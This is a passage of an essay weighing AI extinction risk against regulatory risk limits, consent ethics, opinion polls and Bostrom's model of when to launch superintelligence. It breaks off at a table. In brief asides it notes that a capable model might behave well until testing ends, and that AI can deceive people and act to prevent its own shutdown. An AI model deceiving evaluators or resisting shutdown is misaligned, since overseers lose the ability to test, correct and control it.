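Regulators also want large accidents to be rarer than small ones. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the more radioactive iodine a reactor accident would release, the less likely it should have to be. HSE uses a similar tool, the FN-curve, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. HSE set one point on the curve, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people, based on what Parliament and ministers had been willing to tolerate from the chemical and oil works at Canvey Island on the Thames.

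The simplest way to extend the curve is to let the permitted frequency fall in proportion as the death toll rises:

*F* = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*) = 0.01/*N* per year.

An accident that killed 5,000 people would then have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 a year. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed making the limit fall more steeply as deaths rise. It would have given extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, through a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, as is usual, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC's final goals don't include this weighting.

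For the death of all 8.2 billion people, the formula gives a limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year. It would be a mistake to take this number seriously, because HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting. Nobody could show that any risk was so small either, since the chance of an error in the argument would always be larger. The physicist Arthur Compton, the one person known to have set himself a limit for killing everyone, was far more lenient. He would have left the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million, according to *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superintelligence.

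HSE also thinks society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Extinction is an obvious candidate. But regulators must have some minimum of evidence that the danger is real before they apply this rule, because applying it to every imaginable route to extinction would have meant forbidding the Large Hadron Collider.

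### Converting 10% in ten years

Most of these limits are yearly and Hubinger's figure covers a decade, so the two need a common unit. If *p* is a constant yearly risk, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

Hubinger's estimate is roughly a hundred times the British limit for the public, which is 0.01% a year, and about ten times the limit for workers. HSE puts the risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so on Hubinger's estimate AI would about double the average person's chance of dying in a given year. The added risk for each person on Earth would be close to that of taking one space shuttle flight a year.

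The NRC's guideline applies to each reactor, while Hubinger was talking about all AI, so the comparison should cover all reactors together. If each of the world's 400 or so power reactors only just met the guideline, there would be a large release somewhere about once in 2,500 years. Hubinger's yearly risk of 1 in 95 is about 26 times higher, and it is for a far worse event.

Hubinger thinks present models are fairly safe, so the risk he described isn't quite constant. If nearly all the danger falls in the last five years of the decade, the yearly risk in those years is about 2.1%, or two hundred times the British limit.

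Lower estimates change the result a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid, or about 0.2% a year. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, which is only twice the British limit. With the estimate of 0.08% for slow progress, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 60,000. HSE would tolerate that risk if the developers could show they had reduced it as far as practicable.

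So if we look at the risk to each person, the claim that AI breaks every accepted limit is true on Hubinger's estimate but not on every expert's. The result is different if we count deaths per event. Even in the slow scenario, a catastrophe with at least 820 million deaths would have a yearly probability of about 1 in 6,000, which is roughly the most HSE will tolerate for an accident at a chemical works that kills 50. It's hard to believe that anyone who accepts that limit for 50 deaths would accept a similar probability of 820 million. The critics' argument is stronger here than with the hundredfold figure, because they can rely on the least pessimistic version of the survey.

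### Where the comparison is weak

Drug regulators weigh a drug's risk against a disease that the patient already has, and the patient has agreed to take that risk. A drug with a 10% chance of killing the patient could still be worth approving if the alternative were certain death within months, but regulators wouldn't approve it for healthy people.

A second weakness is that the limits for aircraft depend on a long record of failures. According to If Anyone Builds It, American aviation has had about one fatal accident a year over the last two decades, or one for every 20 million flight hours. After one such accident, investigators found that an engine's fan blade had cracked from metal fatigue after 32,636 cycles of use. They compared it with 15 other cracked blades, which had averaged about 33,000 cycles. Airlines can use such figures to decide when to inspect and replace blades. AI developers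 have no comparable data for superintelligence, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it.

Reactors are a better precedent for the developers than aircraft. American authorities licensed power reactors long before anyone could calculate the odds of a serious accident. According to the NRC, no method existed until a study published in 1975, and even in 1986 the commission admitted that important uncertainties remained because there had been so few severe accidents to learn from. It left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. A developer could fairly reply to critics that society let the nuclear industry start and spread without knowing the odds of a serious accident.

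But the officials who licensed those reactors made up for the missing numbers by assuming the worst about how an accident would go, requiring a containment building, and keeping reactors away from large populations. The American licensing rule that took effect in April 2026 is much more flexible, but it still doesn't let an applicant rely on a single engineered feature or human action for most kinds of accident, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. For AI, the equivalent would be safeguards that hold even if the model turns out to have the wrong goals, though it isn't obvious what would serve as a containment building for a superintelligence.

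Accepted standards also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that operators keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’* connects this to an expansion of nuclear power driven partly by AI's demand for electricity. The commission says it isn't lowering the standard for safety. Still, today's limit is partly a political choice, and the critics' argument would be weak if it depended on one exact figure, but a factor of a hundred leaves plenty of room for the limit to change.

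### Why trials can't rule out extinction

In other ways, a mistake with a drug is much less dangerous than one with AI. When the danger of thalidomide became known, the FDA ran a nationwide campaign to recover every supply of it. The harm was also mostly limited to the people who took the drug and their children, who suffered most. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, and even a smaller one would kill people who had never used the technology.

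Drug trials work only because harm to one volunteer doesn't harm the others. If a drug kills the third volunteer, the researchers can stop before giving it to the fourth, and what they learn protects people outside the trial. A technology that could cause human extinction exposes everyone at once, and if it did cause extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the result. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The technology would also have to stay the same throughout, but AI companies release more capable models every few months.

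Developers release models in stages, first to a few testers and then to more customers, which is a sensible way to catch harms that happen to one user at a time, such as bad medical advice. Staged release is much less useful against a failure that appears only once a system can overpower its testers. Weaker models can't show that failure, and a model strong enough to show it may also be clever enough to behave well until the test is over.

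Some of the method still applies if companies test for a warning sign instead of the catastrophe itself. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* proposes testing how often people can get dangerous help out of a model. According to the essay, a company now typically has three to ten specialists try. If 300,000 attempts by amateurs with up to $1,000 each all failed, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one such amateur in 100,000 would succeed. For groups with about $1 million each, 3,000 failed attempts would show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed. Those attempts would cost about $3 billion, which the leading companies could afford.

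Even so, the essay assumes that the world contains about 100,000 of those amateurs, so one of them could succeed even if a model passed the first test. That test also concerns misuse, and finding out what people can make a model do doesn't show what it would do on its own. The essay estimates that 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug goes on safety and quality, against a few per cent at AI companies. This comparison needs some caution, because the drug figure includes trials that also test whether the drug works.

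The 1962 drug law is demanding but fair, because a company with a safe drug can run trials and prove it. If no possible trial could show that superintelligence is safe, developers could never meet a rule that demanded such proof, so the rule would amount to a ban. There may be good reasons for a ban, but critics would have to give them rather than rely on the comparison with drug companies.

### Deaths from slow approval

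Drug regulation also provides an argument against a ban or halt. A regulator who keeps a good drug off the market causes deaths too, and they are harder to see. The harm to the thalidomide babies was visible, but the family of a man who dies of a heart attack doesn't usually know that a drug sold abroad might have saved him.

In the best-known attack on the 1962 law, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Dale Gieringer estimated in the *Cato Journal* in 1985 that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while its extra caution prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

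Both estimates are open to dispute. The flow of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the law can't be responsible for all of the decline. The top of Gieringer's range is nearly six times the bottom, and his figure for the benefits depends on guessing how many more disasters like thalidomide there would have been under looser rules. But the complaint about delay was reasonable enough for Congress to act on it. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that people had long praised the quality of the agency's reviews and criticized it "for being too slow". In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees, which let the agency increase its reviewing staff by 60%. That year the FDA also formalized a quicker route to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases, on the condition that the maker confirms the benefit afterwards.

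Aviation may have the same problem. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a footnote that flying is now so safe that looser rules could save lives on balance, because cheaper tickets would lead people to fly instead of drive.

So a halt to AI could lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances, and the critics should take that harm into account. But the studies of drug delay compare two kinds of mistake that people can correct. Congress could speed up the FDA once it had become too slow, and the FDA could recover thalidomide. The harm from delaying AI would also grow year by year, and legislators could end the delay when the harm became too great, but they couldn't undo the mistake of allowing AI that caused mass death.

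### Mixing up years, decades and volunteers

The easiest mistake is to compare risks over different lengths of time. A 10% risk from AI over ten years is about a hundred times the British limit, because 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over ten years. Comparing the 10% directly with the annual limit gives a thousand times instead. The mistake can also favour the developers. A person who spent 80 years at the British limit would have a 0.8% chance of dying from that cause, and comparing this lifetime figure with AI's 1.05% a year makes the two risks look similar.

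*If Anyone Builds It* makes a version of this mistake when it compares NASA's limit of 1 in 270 with Amodei's 10–25%. NASA's figure covers 210 days, and Amodei didn't say how many years his covers. Ignoring that difference makes the lower end of his range 27 times NASA's limit. If his 10% covers ten years, as Hubinger's does, the risk over 210 days is about 0.6%, or 1 in 166, which is 1.6 times the limit.

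That smaller ratio can lead people to make the other common mistake of judging a risk to the public by a limit meant for volunteers. The astronauts on SpaceX's first crewed flight told SpaceNews that they understood and accepted the risks of a new spacecraft. Even for people on the ground, HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. On Hubinger's estimate, everyone alive, including children, faces a somewhat higher risk than NASA permits for a few trained astronauts who could have declined to fly.

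## Whether people may be exposed to the risk without their consent

Astronauts can refuse to fly, and the passengers in the thought experiment that opens Häggström's paper can also refuse the risk they are offered. A person and two close relatives are in a taxi nearing a canal when the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no.

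Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the model GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper in August 2025. Nobody knows the odds in Altman's case, far more lives are at stake, and Altman has asked almost none of the people concerned. Häggström thinks each of these differences obliges Altman to be more careful than the driver. But the possible benefits also seem larger in Altman's case, since a good AI model could do much more for people than save them five minutes. Even so, a large benefit doesn't obviously remove the need to ask. If the driver jumped without asking, to get a passenger to a job interview on time, the passengers could still fairly complain after landing safely.

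### Why a risk can be wrong even if it hurts nobody

Philosophers usually test that complaint with Russian roulette. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out. Still, no amount of pleasure for the shooter could justify the act, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it, and a court could fairly punish it. If the revolver had ten chambers, his risk would equal Hubinger's 10%.

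Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tires in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The cars hadn't injured any of the protesters, so the complaint can't have been about an injury.

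### A right against being put at risk

The simplest explanation is that people have a right that others not put them at risk of harm. McCarthy (1997) defends this view, called the Risk Thesis, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. John Oberdiek adds an account of what the victim loses. As Maheshwari and Nyholm summarize it, people who impose a risk claim an authority over others' lives that they don't have, and they take away safe options, much like someone who lays death traps in another person's path. People who object to a risk of extinction can't avoid it by going elsewhere, as a pedestrian can by taking a different street.

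Such a right is problematic because almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car or light a stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

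An obvious repair is to say that the right covers only high risks. Nozick doubted that a believer in rights could draw such a line, because the same person thinks that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. McCarthy has a more practical objection. Suppose a risk of death counts as high at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million. A man with a toxic chemical can dump it in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, which gives a million people a 1 in a million chance each. Only the pond would violate anybody's right. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that the river kills at least one person is

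1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

compared with 0.001% for the pond. A threshold for each person would therefore reward people for spreading a danger as widely as possible. That would be a poor rule for a technology that could endanger everyone.

McCarthy holds that the right not to be exposed to risk covers even the smallest risks, but that it is not absolute. If someone suddenly needs a drug to survive and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away, taking some infringes the neighbour's property rights but is permissible, though the taker then owes compensation. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, McCarthy holds that people may infringe a right when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the harm multiplied by its probability. A Sunday drive that gives a man by the road a one-in-a-million chance of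 death burdens him so little that the pleasure of driving justifies it. A 10% chance of dying soon is a burden 100,000 times as large, and shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by four years on average.

The problem of paralysis is a good argument against forbidding tiny risks, but it does little to justify developing a technology that the developer believes has a 10% chance of causing mass death. We can allow people to make toast and drive without allowing a risk that large. McCarthy thinks some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so great that normally no benefit could justify imposing them without consent. He doesn't say how probable the harm must be for a risk to count as this great.

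McCarthy also thinks that even when the benefit is large enough, people who impose a risk ought to first ask those who would bear it, unless asking would be unduly difficult. It often is, because they don't know who is at risk or there are too many people to ask. AI developers know who is at risk. They can fairly say that eight billion people are hard to consult, but it would be strange if endangering more people reduced the duty to ask. Countries already have ways of consulting millions of people.

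Smith objects to McCarthy's answer with a version of Russian roulette in which the shooter first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet in its six chambers. The risk is 1 in 600,000, yet the act still seems far worse than making toast. McCarthy explains that the shooter intends to impose a risk and the toast-maker doesn't. Smith replies with a shooter whose toaster is broken and who fires only because somebody has promised toast in return. This shooter has no wish to endanger anyone, but the act is hardly better.

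According to Smith, the difference is whether the death would need a special explanation. If making toast kills a neighbour, there must be some explanation, such as faulty wiring. If the gun fires, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to a risk if the bad outcome would be a normal result of the act, however improbable.

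Applied to AI, Smith's test depends less on how probable disaster is thought to be than on how it would happen. Hubinger thinks that nobody yet has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would need no more explanation than the bullet. Newport thinks extinction would require several implausible steps, which would make it more like the house fire. The test doesn't settle which of them is right, but it explains why "we have no plan" is such a damaging admission, even from someone who thinks disaster is unlikely.

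### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that supporters of nuclear energy emphasized how small the risks were, while opponents objected to risking a calamity at all. Hansson wants an ethics that takes the opponents' objection seriously without stopping all technology. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when that right can be overridden.

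Professional risk analysts usually decide whether people may be exposed to a risk by weighing the total benefits against the total risks. Hansson tests this with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so by the analysts' standard the manager should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one man.

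The opposite rule, that a risk must bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, is too strict, since people gain from a rule that lets everybody drive even though most of them gain nothing from a particular stranger's driving. They may also gain from wider exchanges, as when one factory endangers its neighbours to make a product they don't use, while a distant factory endangers other people to make things they do use. Hansson finally proposes that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage. The word "equitable" is meant to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be alone.

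A 10% risk from AI fits badly into such a system, because ordinary people can't impose anything comparable on OpenAI or Anthropic in return. A farmer who never uses AI would bear the same chance of death as a founder with billions of dollars in shares. The developers could answer that the farmer will share in new medicines and cheaper goods, and Hansson's rule would let them continue if those benefits were large enough and reached everyone fairly. But they would have to make that case to the farmer, and a large total benefit to humanity wouldn't be enough.

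Exchanges of risk also work partly because losses average out. A seat belt rule that cuts expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300 will save about 100 people a year in practice, because there are so many accidents. Hansson points out that this averaging does not apply to a nuclear war. Extinction would also end the system of exchange, including any benefits that the people who died were due from it.

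### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, also asks how an action can be justified to each person. An action is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each objection must concern a single person's situation, so the complaints of many people can't be added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint about dying is far stronger than any one person's complaint about discomfort, so killing him is wrong, however many people it would spare.

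Bob's death is certain, but contractualists disagree about how to judge a principle when the harm is uncertain. Some judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, and so weigh each person's complaint in proportion to their probability of harm. Others judge it *ex post*, by the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer, and give that person's complaint its full weight even though nobody knows yet who it will be.

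The two methods give opposite answers about air travel. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Judging by prospects permits air travel, because each person has only a tiny complaint, which the benefits to passengers easily outweigh. Judging by the harm seems to forbid it, because about ten people will be severely injured, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a passenger would have if made to stay at home.

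The risk of an AI catastrophe is different because either everyone would die or nobody would. The table compares it with an imaginary technology that gives each person an independent 10% chance of death.

| Risk | Complaint judged beforehand | Complaint judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debris from aircraft | One-in-a-million chance of severe injury | Severe injury, at full weight |
| A separate 10% chance of death for each of 8.2 billion people | 10% chance of death | Death, at full weight |
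| One 10% chance that everybody dies | 10% chance of death | Probably only a 10% chance of death |

The last entry follows from Endörfer's view that a harm is foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. If the 10% risks are separate, about 820 million people will almost certainly die. If everyone shares one risk, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies, and Endörfer accepts that the ex post method may then discount the complaint too. The method is therefore less strict about a risk shared by all of humanity than about falling debris. That is hard to believe, and critics of AI would be unwise to rely on the method.

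Refusing to add up complaints causes another problem. Suppose a patient is certain to die without a new treatment but has a 40% chance of surviving if AI development continues. A halt would take away that chance, while continuing would expose each healthy person to a 10% risk of death. If we compare complaints one at a time, the patient's is the strongest, so it prevails even though eight billion other people are at risk. A contractualist could plausibly reply that people have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to rescue them. Without that reply, the theory is surprisingly favorable to the developers.

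Compensation is the usual way to soften such conflicts. The philosopher Rahul Kumar defends air travel on the condition that airlines take due care and that anyone hit by debris can claim compensation. Endörfer thinks victims should be compensated for the whole injury, however unlikely it was. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would call for far more compensation than any company could pay. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion and kept that value after the disaster, it could pay about $2,400 for each of 820 million deaths.

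### Power over other people's safety

All these theories are about how large the risk is and who bears it, while Maheshwari and Nyholm focus more on who decides. They borrow from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could become cruel. In their account, a risk is dominating when the people exposed to it depend on somebody who can impose it at will and with impunity. In the Arizona case, companies moved their tests there from California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required them to consult the residents.

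Most people depend on the leading AI companies in much the same way. They can't test or veto a model before its release, or move somewhere a superintelligence wouldn't reach. Governments can pass laws and courts can hear claims, which partly checks the companies' power, so the domination is a matter of degree. In a poll of 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of American adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

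This complaint does not depend on Hubinger's figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can still object that a few executives decide whether everyone else should bear it. But the remedy for unchecked power is control, which might not require a halt. A company that needed a licence and had to stop when a regulator told it to would have less power over the public, even if its technology were just as dangerous. Handing the technology to a government that developed it in secret would not help much, because a few people would still make the decision for everyone at risk.

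### What could replace individual consent

If nobody can get the consent of all eight billion people, perhaps a collective decision could replace it. Hansson raised a dilemma for this idea in a 2006 paper that Häggström discusses. If every person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and much of the technology that made societies rich would never have existed. With anything less than a veto, some people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then inappropriate to speak of informed consent.

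In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined the same difficulty for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, because it too could affect almost everyone on the planet. A country that reflected sunlight into space would change the weather for people who had refused their consent. But if it held back because they refused, other people would have to live with warming they hadn't agreed to either. When every option is risky, giving each person a veto leads to a stalemate, as Hansson also warns.

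AI developers can fairly argue that a halt also imposes something on people, since patients who die waiting for a treatment never consented to the wait. But the comparison with climate change is limited, because other people's emissions cause the warming, whereas critics of AI don't cause the diseases that it might cure. Most people think it is harder to justify creating a new danger for someone than leaving them with an old one. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would disagree.

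Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". Collective consent is weaker than the consent of each person affected, and needs a different defence. Majority approval alone isn't enough, since a household vote wouldn't make it acceptable to shoot at a man asleep upstairs. Democracies do impose risks on outvoted minorities, for instance when they set speed limits. This is tolerable partly because the minority had a say and can try to reverse the decision later, which nobody could do after an extinction.

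An election could give real authority to impose the risk only if voters knew what they were deciding. Häggström calls for campaigns focused on AI risk and a well-informed electorate, and wrote in 2025 that neither existed. AI has since become a much bigger political issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a month before the midterm elections that data centers had become prominent in major races, and that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. But a vote for a candidate who opposes a local data center is very weak evidence of how much extinction risk the voter would accept.

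Legislation is a better substitute for consent, because a legislature can hear evidence, attach conditions and reverse its decision. Legislation can also reduce the domination that Maheshwari and Nyholm describe. But no legislature has voted to accept a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the lack of a law against building superintelligence isn't a decision to permit it. The US Congress represents only about 4% of the people who would be at risk.

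A treaty could cover more of the people exposed to the risk, although some of the governments that signed it wouldn't be democratic. A treaty that halted the work would be easier to justify than one that allowed it, because a halt needs the agreement of the few countries able to build superintelligence, while permission to endanger the whole world would seem to need everybody's. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two rival powers that can each race or pause. They find that a joint pause can serve both powers' interests if each considers losing control of AI bad enough compared with losing the race. If they are right, a treaty may be more achievable than critics assume, but a government's decision to sign out of self-interest wouldn't mean that its citizens had consented.

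### What the polls have found

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter behind much of the campaign against superintelligence. The letter calls for a prohibition until there is both scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute released a poll with the letter, and one of its results, 64%, is now often cited in the debate.

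For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It first described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. Asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% said either that it should wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. Another 16% accepted normal business development or wanted it developed as quickly as possible, and 16% were in between.

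In the poll, 30% of the sample said superintelligence should never be developed, which amounts to a ban, and about 34% said it shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe, which amounts to a moratorium. Neither position had a majority alone. Reports of the poll often combine the two answers and leave out the word "never". Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe, and Roussel and colleagues describe the result in the same way.

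The Future of Life Institute overstated another number. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% include roughly 11% who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, and everyone who was undecided.

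The same poll found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% support for an immediate pause until it is proven safe. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. They may have been willing to accept either, but a legislator couldn't tell from the poll which one to enact.

Bryson Gillette also found that 79% of people who knew most about AI's current abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. The knowledge test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone inclined to believe alarming things about AI had an advantage. This weakens the evidence that informed people worry more. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development.

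Newer polls are mostly about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that Ortutay and Sanders describe all asked about how fast AI is advancing. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked about regulation. All four surveyed American adults.

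| Poll | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents, 66% of Republicans |
| Rutgers University | August 2026 | 59% for strict regulation because of the risks, 25% for minimal regulation to promote innovation |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

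The 64% in the last row is unrelated to the 64% from 2025. Citing it as support for banning superintelligence would be a mistake, since someone can think AI is moving too fast because of lost jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Together, the polls support the ban on superintelligence in Sanders's proposal somewhat better than the pause on all AI development.

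None of these questions asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of death in return for stated benefits. Even if one had, a poll couldn't authorise anybody to impose the risk, because two thousand people picked at random have no authority over the rest. A poll can't enact a ban for the same reason. Respondents may also have thought about the question for only a few seconds, so legislators could learn more from surveys that explain the arguments first. For example, a questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) presents some experts' fear of uncontrollable AI and then the views of experts who disagree.

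Polls can, however, refute a claim that the public has quietly agreed. They are better evidence of refusal than of consent, because only consent has to be informed. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding it, but a surgeon does wrong to operate on a patient who agreed without understanding it. If 64% of Americans had told Bryson Gillette that the developers should go ahead, the developers would still have had to show that those people understood the risk, and would have had no answer from anyone outside the United States.

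## How much risk the benefits could justify

None of the pollsters asked how large a benefit would make a risk of extinction worth taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate an answer. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to convince people that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it could. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people alive today might be better off taking even a high risk, because without superintelligence they will all die anyway.

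### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a dangerous bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months. The operation may kill the patient, but if it works, it adds years of better health. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home alive. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that everyone dies if anybody builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including old age.

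His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

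(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a success, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant death rate *m*, people live for another 1/*m* years on average. Launching is therefore better when (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or

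*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after a success were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Suppose a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a 1% chance of curing old age, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years, and the limit would still be 25%. It's hard to believe that a 1% chance of curing old age could justify a 25% chance of killing everyone.

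Bostrom knows that most people don't value years of life this way. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He also tries versions in which distant years count for less, or in which each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. Discounting future years by 3% a year reduces the limit from 97% to about 44%. That is a large change from an ordinary assumption, though 44% is still more than four times Hubinger's estimate.

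### When it pays to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope of a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it by a constant fraction each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The average person's remaining life, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

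The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

In this model the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. Waiting another year therefore costs about 2.5% of the launch's chance of success, and is worthwhile only if research reduces the risk by more than that. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting costs about 1.25 percentage points and removes about five, which easily justifies the delay. If the risk is 10%, a year costs about 2.25 points and removes only one. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*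 include these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
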